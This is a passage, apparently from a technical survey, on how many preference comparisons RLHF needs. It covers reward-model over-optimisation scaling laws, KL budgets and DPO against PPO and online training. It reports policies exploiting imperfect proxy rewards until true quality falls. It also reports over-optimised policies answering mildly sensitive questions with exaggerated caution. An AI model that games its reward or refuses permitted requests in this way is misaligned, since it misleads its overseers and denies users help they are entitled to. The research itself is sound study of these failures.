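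Most of the benefit came from careful human work. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4, while labels from people who followed the full procedure raised it to 74.2. In a related test, filtering by language models without human examples added 0.1 points, which may be noise. Cleaner labels made much less difference in the DPO experiments on delta learning and Tülu 3, possibly because those studies measured the quality of the tuned model's responses, while reward-model benchmarks measure how well a model predicts labels.

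Richer labels can also reduce the number of pairs needed. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses signs of how strong each preference is, such as annotator agreement. On one benchmark, it matches the standard loss with about 30% fewer pairs.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Held-out accuracy is an average over pairs that resemble the training data, so it can be high even when the reward model badly overrates a few unusual responses. Optimisation moves the policy toward whatever responses score highest, including kinds that the data hardly covers, so the policy learns to produce the overrated ones.

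Small datasets make such errors more likely. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a response that wins its only comparison has no finite best-fitting score, because the loss keeps falling as the score rises. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows, for a simplified case with a fixed list of responses, that fitting a reward model in the standard way to a finite set of comparisons leads to over-optimisation. A neural network's scores are less extreme because all responses share its weights, but they are still unreliable for responses that few comparisons cover.

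The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling. The policy writes $n$ responses, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay the same, but the distribution of its answers shifts, by a KL divergence of

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence between the best-of-$n$ policy and the initial policy is 1.8 nats for $n = 16$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$, and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$. Each tenfold increase in $n$ adds about 2.3 nats, so best-of-$n$ takes a lot of compute long before it moves the policy as far as reinforcement learning can.

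WebGPT's 16,000 comparisons were enough for a clear gain under this mild form of optimisation. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same 175-billion-parameter model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model achieved only 58%, and combining it with best-of-$n$ added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have been more robust to best-of-$n$ than to reinforcement learning because most of its training answers came from policies that used either best-of-$n$ or no optimisation.

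Wang and colleagues also used best-of-64 to compare reward models trained on three human preference datasets. With 7B models, the selected responses scored 65.9 on ArenaHard after training on 7,000 pairs, 67.9 after 100,000 and 72.4 after 800,000. With 72B models, the scores were 88.5, 89.2 and 90.4. The hundredfold increase in pairs raised scores less for the stronger models. The datasets also differ in content, so size alone may not explain the gains. Training first on the forum votes raised the 7B score with 7,000 pairs to 70.3, above the 67.9 reached with 100,000 pairs and no forum votes.

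The best amount of data also depended on the test. When a 72B reward model trained only on forum votes chose among 256 responses, the AlpacaEval score peaked after 600,000 pairs, while the ArenaHard score kept rising until about 10 million.

### An experiment with an artificial judge

To see when optimisation goes too far, researchers need to measure true quality at many points during optimisation, which takes a great many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by letting a large reward model stand in for people:

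1. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. These scores are the gold reward.
2. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring one as better. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 served for validation.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. The scores of these models are the proxy reward.
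4. They optimised a policy against each proxy, with best-of-$n$ or with PPO, and recorded the gold reward along the way.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. To describe the fall, they measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The square root is a natural scale because a small change to a policy alters its reward in proportion to the size of the change, but alters the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, had already reported that reward rises roughly linearly with $d$ during much of training.

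The gold reward, counted from zero at the start, followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and take different values in the two formulas. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the rate at which optimisation initially increases the gold reward, and $\beta$ determines how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak comes at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, with a gold reward of 1.25. By 25 nats the gain is gone. If a better reward model halves $\beta$, the peak gain doubles to 2.5 and comes at 25 nats.

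Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using experiments with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula must be wrong near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

Ordinary noise explains only part of the gap between proxy and gold rewards. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus an independent, normally distributed error with a quarter of the gold reward's variance, then the gold reward rises on average by 80% of any rise in the proxy and never falls. It falls only if the errors grow as responses become less like the training data. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this kind to account for most of $\beta$.

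### What happened with more comparisons

Gao and colleagues held the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More data raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. They could not find a clean formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with data size, although they had found one for the reward model's parameter count.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Larger reward models improved faster above this threshold but needed nearly as many comparisons to reach it. The team cautions that this result contradicted some of its other internal results, so the threshold may be specific to this setup. The labels also matched the gold model's preferences perfectly. Human labels are noisier, so more human comparisons could be needed.

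A short training run might have caused the threshold, since fewer comparisons also mean fewer weight updates. The researchers tested this by training some reward models for four passes on 2,000 comparisons. Random guessing gives a validation loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693.

| Training data | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
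| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Four passes over the small set took as many updates as one pass over the large one, but the new comparisons lowered the loss about 14 times as much as the repeated passes did. The gold reward after optimisation improved substantially with new data but did not change with repeated passes. A developer who has too few comparisons therefore cannot make up for it by training the reward model longer.

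Reward models with the same validation loss seemed about equally resistant to over-optimisation, whether they reached that loss with more data or more parameters. The evidence is weak, but if the pattern holds, a larger reward model could partly replace extra labels. A 6-billion-parameter policy over-optimised no more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign here that larger policies need more comparisons.

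*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a similar gold-model design and also found that larger training sets raised the final gold reward. At each data size, combining several reward models and giving less weight to uncertain scores raised it further.

### A law for data and divergence together

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing formula for data size. They find that the largest achievable gain in gold reward scales as

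$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the largest average divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain. With a small budget, more comparisons don't help, and with few comparisons, a larger budget doesn't.

The law comes from a deliberately simple model of preference tuning. There is a large collection of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$, which represents how far comparisons made for some prompts carry over to others. The developer picks $M$ pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The starting policy also chooses without knowing the rewards, so its average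 reward is $\mu$. For any policy that uses the comparisons and stays within the budget, the expected gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof establishes a separate limit for the budget and for the data.

For the budget, it uses a standard inequality that relates averages under two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q] + \log \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{f}\big]$$

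Let $Q$ describe the starting policy, $P$ the tuned policy, and $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the gold reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so $R$ is normally distributed under $Q$ and the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. The divergence is at most $K$. Dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

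This holds for every $t$, and $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ makes the right-hand side smallest, which gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the data, the proof counts responses. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ of them. Nothing in the data bears on the rest, whose expected reward remains $\mu$, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared responses suit the prompt. The policy therefore cannot do better than someone who sees the true rewards of those responses and picks the best, or settles for $\mu$ if all of them are worse. Let $Z$ be that person's gain, and write $c$ for $\exp(t^2\sigma^2/2)$, which is never below 1. Then

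$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le 1 + 2pMc \le c\,(1+2pM)$$

Since $e^{t\mathbb{E}[Z]}$ is never larger than $\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$, taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta \le \mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

Choosing the best $t$ again gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The logarithm appears because the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

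The table gives the data limit in standard deviations of gold reward, along with the KL budget at which the two limits meet.

| Comparisons | Ceiling, $p = 1$ | Limits meet at | Ceiling, $p = 0.01$ | Limits meet at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90 | 7.6 nats | 2.47 | 3.0 nats |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 9.9 nats | 3.26 | 5.3 nats |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 12.2 nats | 3.90 | 7.6 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 14.5 nats | 4.45 | 9.9 nats |

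With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling by 11%, from about 4.45 to 4.94 standard deviations. Doubling the ceiling of 4.45 would take about 80 quadrillion comparisons. If only one response in a hundred suits a given prompt, a developer needs 100 times as many comparisons to reach the same ceiling.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come reasonably close to this limit. Their method picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair once, which gives a complete ranking. With 10,000 comparisons, it can rank 141 responses. The policy then draws a random group of about $e^K$ suitable responses and picks the highest-ranked. When both the data and the budget are large, the upper limit is about $\sqrt{2}$ times the gain from this method. Noisy labels don't change the form of the law, because each response is compared many times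 and the errors average out.

The theorem limits the possible gain but does not predict over-optimisation. The proxy in the construction is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the comparisons, so its average score for the chosen responses equals their average gold reward. Extra divergence would then neither raise nor lower the gold reward. Real reward models are less reliable, and their errors cause the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed.

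### Testing the law from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA supplied the labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Qwen3 4B wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which the team paired into 300 comparisons per prompt. Training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The team then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, optimised against each proxy and recorded the highest average gold reward at any level of optimisation.

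They fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$, with four choices of $f$, to the peaks from ten training sizes. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation that each curve explains, for some of the settings. Tilting, an alternative to best-of-$n$, gives each response a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score.

| Proxy and labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
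|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact | Best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results rule out a gain proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they distinguish much less clearly between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, $\log M$ fits slightly better. With exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better by a statistically significant margin for the two larger proxies, but not for the 0.6B proxy.

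The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have nearly the same shape over this range. If both pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ between them by more than about 4% of the total rise. The choice matters more for extrapolation. Increasing the data a hundredfold, to 30 million comparisons, would add another 74% of that rise under $\log M$ and 58% under $\sqrt{\log M}$.

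The pattern held even when label noise made about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking. It also held even though gold rewards were not normally distributed. For all four prompts that the team examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

The experiment leaves several questions open:

- The labels came from a reward model. Human preferences may be harder to learn, and neither the proxy nor the gold model may capture what people want.
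- The team trained no policy. Best-of-$n$ and tilting only choose among responses that the original model had already written, so the law remains untested under reinforcement learning.
- Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so $M$ rose only because the number of prompts rose, from 2 to 1,000. Plain $\log M$ would fit exactly as well with the number of prompts in place of $M$. The experiment cannot show what 300 comparisons on one prompt are worth against one comparison on each of 300 prompts, and the Tülu 3 results suggest that this matters.
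- The number of weight updates rose as well. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest training set allowed one update and the largest 500. Gao and colleagues' experiment with repeated passes makes it less likely that updates alone explain the gain.

The match between theory and experiment is also looser than the high $R^2$ values suggest. The theory assumes that comparisons carry no information about responses outside the dataset, but all the test responses in the experiment were new, so the reward models could rank them only by generalising from others. The theory can apply only if its "responses" stand for kinds of response that recur across prompts and $p$ stands for how often they recur, which nobody has measured for a real dataset.

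### From a number of comparisons to a KL budget

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow in line with $\log(pM)$. A tenfold increase in comparisons then allows about 2.3 more nats of KL. For best-of-$n$ sampling, this means the useful $n$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

This rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one, because $p$ is unknown and the published fits test how high the gold reward peaks, not the KL divergence at which it peaks. The largest $n$ in the experiment, 8,192, corresponds to 8.0 nats, well below the 13.3 nats at which the two limits would meet for 300,000 comparisons if $p$ were 1.

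A budget for best-of-$n$ also cannot carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain, partly because many changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward. Anthropic's runs typically stayed below 100 nats, a limit best-of-$n$ could never approach. A stronger KL penalty did not make the proxy more reliable. At a given divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted much like early stopping.

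A developer can instead look for the stopping point during training by checking the policy with a reward model trained on different comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes such a test with human labels. The team split its comparisons in two, roughly 70,000 in each half if it used the whole static set, and trained a reward model on each half. It optimised policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. The scores agreed for longer when the reward models were larger. The test can miss errors that both reward models share, and it leaves only half of the labels for training the reward model that the policy is optimised against.

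The number of comparisons needed may differ between kinds of prompt. At one stage of the same project, policies were over-optimised for harmlessness but could still improve on helpfulness. They responded to any slightly sensitive question with exaggerated caution, such as advice to seek therapy. Refusing is easy to learn, and the harmlessness comparisons contained few examples of better responses.

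New comparisons on the policy's latest responses can extend the budget. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, adds

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

to the final gold reward. Going from one round to four therefore adds twice as much as going from one to two. The calculation assumes that every round's reward model is as good as the first, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer spreads a fixed number of labels over more rounds.

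Anthropic's team tested something close to that by training two reward models on the same number of helpfulness comparisons, about 44,000. One set compared only responses from the team's initial model. The other had about 15,000 comparisons each from the initial model, from best-of-$n$ sampling and from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. The team then trained a policy against each reward model with the same settings, and people clearly preferred the policy from the mixed set.

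## Do the same labels go further in offline or online training?

The same labels usually improve a policy more when they train a reward model that scores the policy's fresh responses than when DPO trains on them directly. The advantage ranges from under one point in a careful 2024 comparison to more than 20 points on one chat test in 2025. Offline training can recover part of this advantage, especially if it uses pairs of the policy's own responses or gets its labels from a good preference model. The largest measured reduction in the number of labels needed is about tenfold, in an experiment with simulated raters.

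### DPO and PPO on the same pairs

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from Tülu 2 13B, a predecessor of Tülu 3 that had received only supervised training. This starting model averaged 56.8 over 11 benchmarks grouped into six skills. They first tuned it with DPO on 14 preference datasets, counting UltraFeedback twice because they turned its ratings into labels in two ways.

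| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Forum votes | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| SHP-2 | Forum votes | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback, separate ratings averaged | AI | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall rating | AI | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 51.5 |
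| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | AI | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| Orca Pairs | AI | 12,859 | 57.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| Capybara | AI | 7,563 | 57.2 |
| PRM800k | People | 6,949 | 56.9 |

The number of pairs is a poor predictor of the result. HelpSteer did as well as HH-RLHF, which has 17 times as many pairs. The Chatbot Arena data, which comes from volunteers comparing chatbots, lowered the average mainly because it made the model less safe.

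For five of the datasets, the team then trained a reward model on the preference pairs and ran PPO on the prompts from those pairs, so DPO and PPO used the same labels. To save computation, the team cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. The last column below gives the DPO score on the full dataset, which shows the effect of the extra labels.

| Dataset | Pairs for both routes | DPO | PPO | DPO on all pairs |
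|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 60,908 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 (500,000) |
| HH-RLHF | 60,908 | 57.8 | 57.9 | 58.1 (158,530) |
| Nectar | 60,908 | 58.4 | 58.7 | 59.2 (180,099) |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 54.7 | 55.9 | Same pairs |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 61.0 | 62.2 | Same pairs |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. If the two methods were equally good, one would beat the other on all five about one time in sixteen. On the three datasets the team had cut down, PPO recovered between a third and just over half of what DPO gained from the removed pairs. These differences are small enough that noise could matter, but they don't suggest that PPO could replace several times as many labels. The choice of dataset mattered far more, with a gap of 9.5 points between the best and the worst.

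The difference between PPO and DPO also varied by skill. PPO scored higher on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but lower on truthfulness (2.5). Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were much more likely to work through a problem step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

### Better reward models and different prompts

PPO has two inputs that DPO lacks, a reward model and a separate set of prompts, and the team varied both. It trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets. It also compared UltraFeedback's own prompts with a set that also drew on 20,000 mathematics and 20,000 coding prompts.

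| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | PPO average, UltraFeedback prompts | PPO average, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The larger UltraFeedback reward model was much better at picking the best of 16 responses, but it raised the PPO average by only 0.6 points. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, where the score rose from 53 to 58. Training the reward model on more labelled data slightly lowered the PPO average at both sizes, even though it raised the 13B model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points.

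The mixed prompts lowered the overall average with every reward model and didn't reliably help with mathematics or code. The team cut the mixed set to the same size, 60,908 prompts, so this tests a different selection of prompts rather than a larger pool. UltraFeedback was probably varied enough already, so the new prompts mostly replaced others.

Unlabelled prompts helped much more when the team targeted a single skill. It ran PPO on prompts from the GSM8K training set, without their answers, and scored the responses with a reward model. With the best 70B reward model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 46% before PPO to 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback's own, perhaps because its scores were unreliable on prompts unlike those in its training data. Online training can therefore use existing labels to improve a model in a new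 area, but only if the reward model generalises to that area.

### Wider gaps in safety and code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a larger advantage for PPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They tuned Llama 2 7B on about 170,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. DPO scored 0.61, several rounds of DPO on newly generated responses scored 0.68, and PPO scored 0.72. When GPT-4 compared PPO's responses with DPO's, it preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%.

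On SafeRLHF, 55.4% of responses were safe after DPO, against 99.5% after PPO. Supervised training on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised DPO's figure to 71.8%, and removing pairs whose two responses were both safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Four rounds of DPO on fresh responses reached 99.9%, although those responses were less helpful than PPO's. Much of the original gap between DPO and PPO therefore came from a mismatch between the stored responses and the model's own, which a developer could fix without buying any labels.

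The results on competitive programming are harder to interpret. On CodeContests, the supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO reduced it to zero. The DPO model wrote meaningless code, so training had broken down and we can learn little from its score about how useful the preference pairs were. A basic version of PPO also did badly on introductory problems from another coding dataset, cutting the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. PPO reached 44.4% only after Xu and colleagues normalised the advantages, enlarged the batches and updated the reference model along with the policy.

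### When the best response is missing from the pairs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the advantage of online training in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data represents the responses a policy might write. DPO is safe only if the data covers everything the trained policy could write, while online RL needs the data to cover only the responses the policy can reach without moving too far from the reference model.

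Suppose that a model can answer a prompt in three ways. It writes A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10%. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 2, so C is the best, but every stored pair compares A with B. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{0.45}{0.45}\,e^{1-0} \approx 2.72$$

The loss puts no condition on C. These three policies all fit the pairs perfectly:

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss | Average reward if C is worth 2 | Average reward if C is worth −2 |
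|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.87 | −1.73 |

A million more comparisons of A with B would not help DPO choose between them.

In online training, the policy writes C itself, and a group of 16 rollouts includes it 81% of the time. If the reward model correctly gives C a score of 2, the best policy under the KL penalty writes A 51% of the time, B 19% and C 31%. Its average reward is 1.12, up from 0.65 before training. If C is worth −2 but the reward model still gives it 2, the same policy averages −0.11, which is worse than no training. Online sampling produces the missing response, but the reward model still has to score it correctly without having been trained on a comparison that includes it.

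The KL penalty limits the damage from such mistakes. Song and colleagues show that if every reward-model score lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$. DPO has no such limit, because its loss depends only on the stored responses. They measure coverage by the largest ratio

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

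The maximum runs over all possible policies for DPO but only over policies within the KL limit for online RL, so it is never larger for online RL and may be much smaller. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on responses like those in the data, each method falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. These are upper limits on the shortfall, so online RL has a better guarantee but won't necessarily perform better in every case.

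In a real language model, the three responses would share weights, so the pairs could affect C too. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, took a single DPO step on one pair. Unrelated responses barely changed, but a response similar in meaning to the better one became noticeably more likely. Stored pairs can therefore raise the probability of missing responses that resemble the preferred ones.

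To test the theory, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh, unlabelled responses from the model being trained. On Reddit summaries, this raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% with the same preference pairs and reduced its KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. Some of the benefit of online training therefore comes from sampling the model's own responses, even without labelling them. PPO still had a higher win rate on this task.

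### Fresh responses with the same scorer

Comparisons of DPO with PPO change both the loss and the source of the responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two by keeping the DPO loss and varying how often they updated the model that generated the responses to match the policy being trained. In the offline runs, the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated all the responses. The same answer checker scored the responses in every mathematics run, and the same reward model scored those in every chat run.

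| Training | How often the writer is updated | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's gain on the mathematics test, 46% on ArenaHard and only 24% on AlpacaEval. All of its responses came from the starting model, so pairs that are on-policy when training begins don't stay good enough as the policy changes. The model that generates the responses did not need constant updating, though. Updating it every 100 steps gave a score of 58.9 on the mathematics test, as good as any other setting.

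GRPO and online DPO performed similarly, which suggests that the loss matters less than fresh responses. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) also compared GRPO, PPO and on-policy DPO, using the same 7,500 prompts and reward model for each. GRPO did best, but all three worked. Because repeated DPO succeeded on mathematics, the failures that Xu and colleagues saw on code look more like problems with their training setup than a basic limit of the method.

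Online training doesn't always do much better than offline training. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on the 7,473 GSM8K training problems, offline with DPO on pairs of the model's own responses and online with a version of GRPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, the online model scored 58.0% on GSM8K and the DPO model 49.1%. At 0.5 billion, DPO was slightly ahead, at 34.0% against 32.5%. On the harder MATH test, five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another at 1.5 billion parameters, and Li thinks much of the GSM8K gap reflects learning the expected answer format. Li did no online runs at 7 billion parameters, where DPO raised the score from 75.8% to 83.9%, so the study can't show whether the gap persists in larger models.

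### How much can offline training recover?

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, offer another explanation of the gap, one that has little to do with fresh responses. They ask why iterative DPO usually does better than offline training when both start from the same labelled pairs. A preference model trained on those pairs cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, so having it label new responses should add nothing.

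They reproduced the gap with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, using a larger reward model's scores as the ground truth. A separate preference model, trained from the same starting checkpoint on the same pairs, learned more from the labels than the DPO policy did. It estimated the true preference probabilities better than the policy's implicit reward did, and it judged newly written responses more accurately.

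An offline method can use this advantage too. Zhang and colleagues train a preference model on the pairs, then use its probabilities as soft labels for the same pairs. A pair might then count as a 73% preference for the better response instead of 100%, which keeps DPO from widening the margin between the two responses indefinitely. Across chat tests and other tasks, this method matched iterative DPO with about 42% less training time and without generating new responses. The preference model can be a different language model from the policy, so some of the gain may come from that model's earlier training.

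This is consistent with the results of Lanchantin and colleagues, whose offline run already used a separate reward model's labels, so its shortfall must have come from stale responses. The offline DPO run of Zhang and colleagues had neither a separate reward model's labels nor fresh responses. A developer who stays offline can recover the part of the gap that comes from better labels. Training on pairs of the model's own responses recovers some of the rest, as when Llama 3 Instruct gained 8.6 AlpacaEval points from 6,000 such pairs.

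Regenerating the responses once may not be enough to clearly improve the model. Kim and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B on UltraFeedback with DPO, then replaced each preferred response with the best of the model's own attempts, as chosen by a reward model. The model trained on the new pairs beat the original DPO model on 52.7% of prompts, a difference too small to distinguish from an even split with 805 prompts. After a second round, with responses from the new model, the win rate over the original was 58.6%.

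Offline training is most attractive when each rollout takes a lot of time or compute. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent that takes many steps per attempt at a task. The supervised model attempts each task several times, a judge scores the attempts, and each of the two best is paired with each of the two worst. This produced about 21,000 pairs for DPO, or four pairs for each of roughly 5,000 tasks. All the rollouts happen before DPO begins, so the agent doesn't need to use its tools during training.

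### Spending labels over several rounds

Iterative DPO lies between the two routes. A typical version works as follows:

1. The developer trains a preference model on the labelled pairs.
2. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt in this round's share of the pool.
3. The preference model picks the best and worst response to each prompt.
4. DPO trains the policy on these new pairs, and the next round begins with the updated policy.

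Splitting 60,000 prompts across three rounds gives each round 20,000 different prompts. Online DPO shortens each round to a single update, so the policy writes new responses for every update.

Neither method needs new human labels after the start, because a model labels the new responses, but that model's mistakes carry over into training. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) shows that as online DPO samples more responses, its objective approaches that of reinforcement learning against the same reward model, and so takes on any bias in the rewards. A developer who wants people to correct these mistakes has to reserve some of the human labels for later. The table shows four ways to use 60,000 labels.

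| Design | Labels before training | Labels during training | Who judges the policy's new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 60,000 | None | Nobody |
| Iterative DPO with a preference model | 60,000 | None | The preference model |
| Three rounds of labelling | 20,000 | 20,000 before each later round | Labellers, and a reward model trained on all labels so far |
| Continuous labelling | None | 64 at a time, in about 940 batches | Labellers, and a reward model that keeps learning |

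Labels collected later can cover responses that the first batch missed. In the three-response example, two independent draws from the starting model include exactly one C 18% of the time, so 1,000 new pairs would contain about 180 comparisons of C with A or B. Once the policy produces C 31% of the time, about 42% of new pairs include that comparison. Sampling from the current policy automatically puts more labels on the responses it has started to favour, where a mistake would do the most harm.

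Very small rounds can be a problem if each one learns only from its own labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that every round of on-policy DPO improves coverage for the next, but only if the batch is large enough. Below that size, the update may be too inaccurate to give the next round better data. Updating one reward model throughout training avoids starting again from a few labels each round.

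Human labelling also limits the number of rounds. The six-week contract in Lambert's example allows about six rounds, while continuous labelling requires people to provide labels as the model trains.

### A tenfold saving with simulated raters

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) measured how many labels this timing could save in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced human raters. It sampled each label from its estimated preference probabilities, so the labels contained some noise.

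The researchers compared four ways of gathering the labels:
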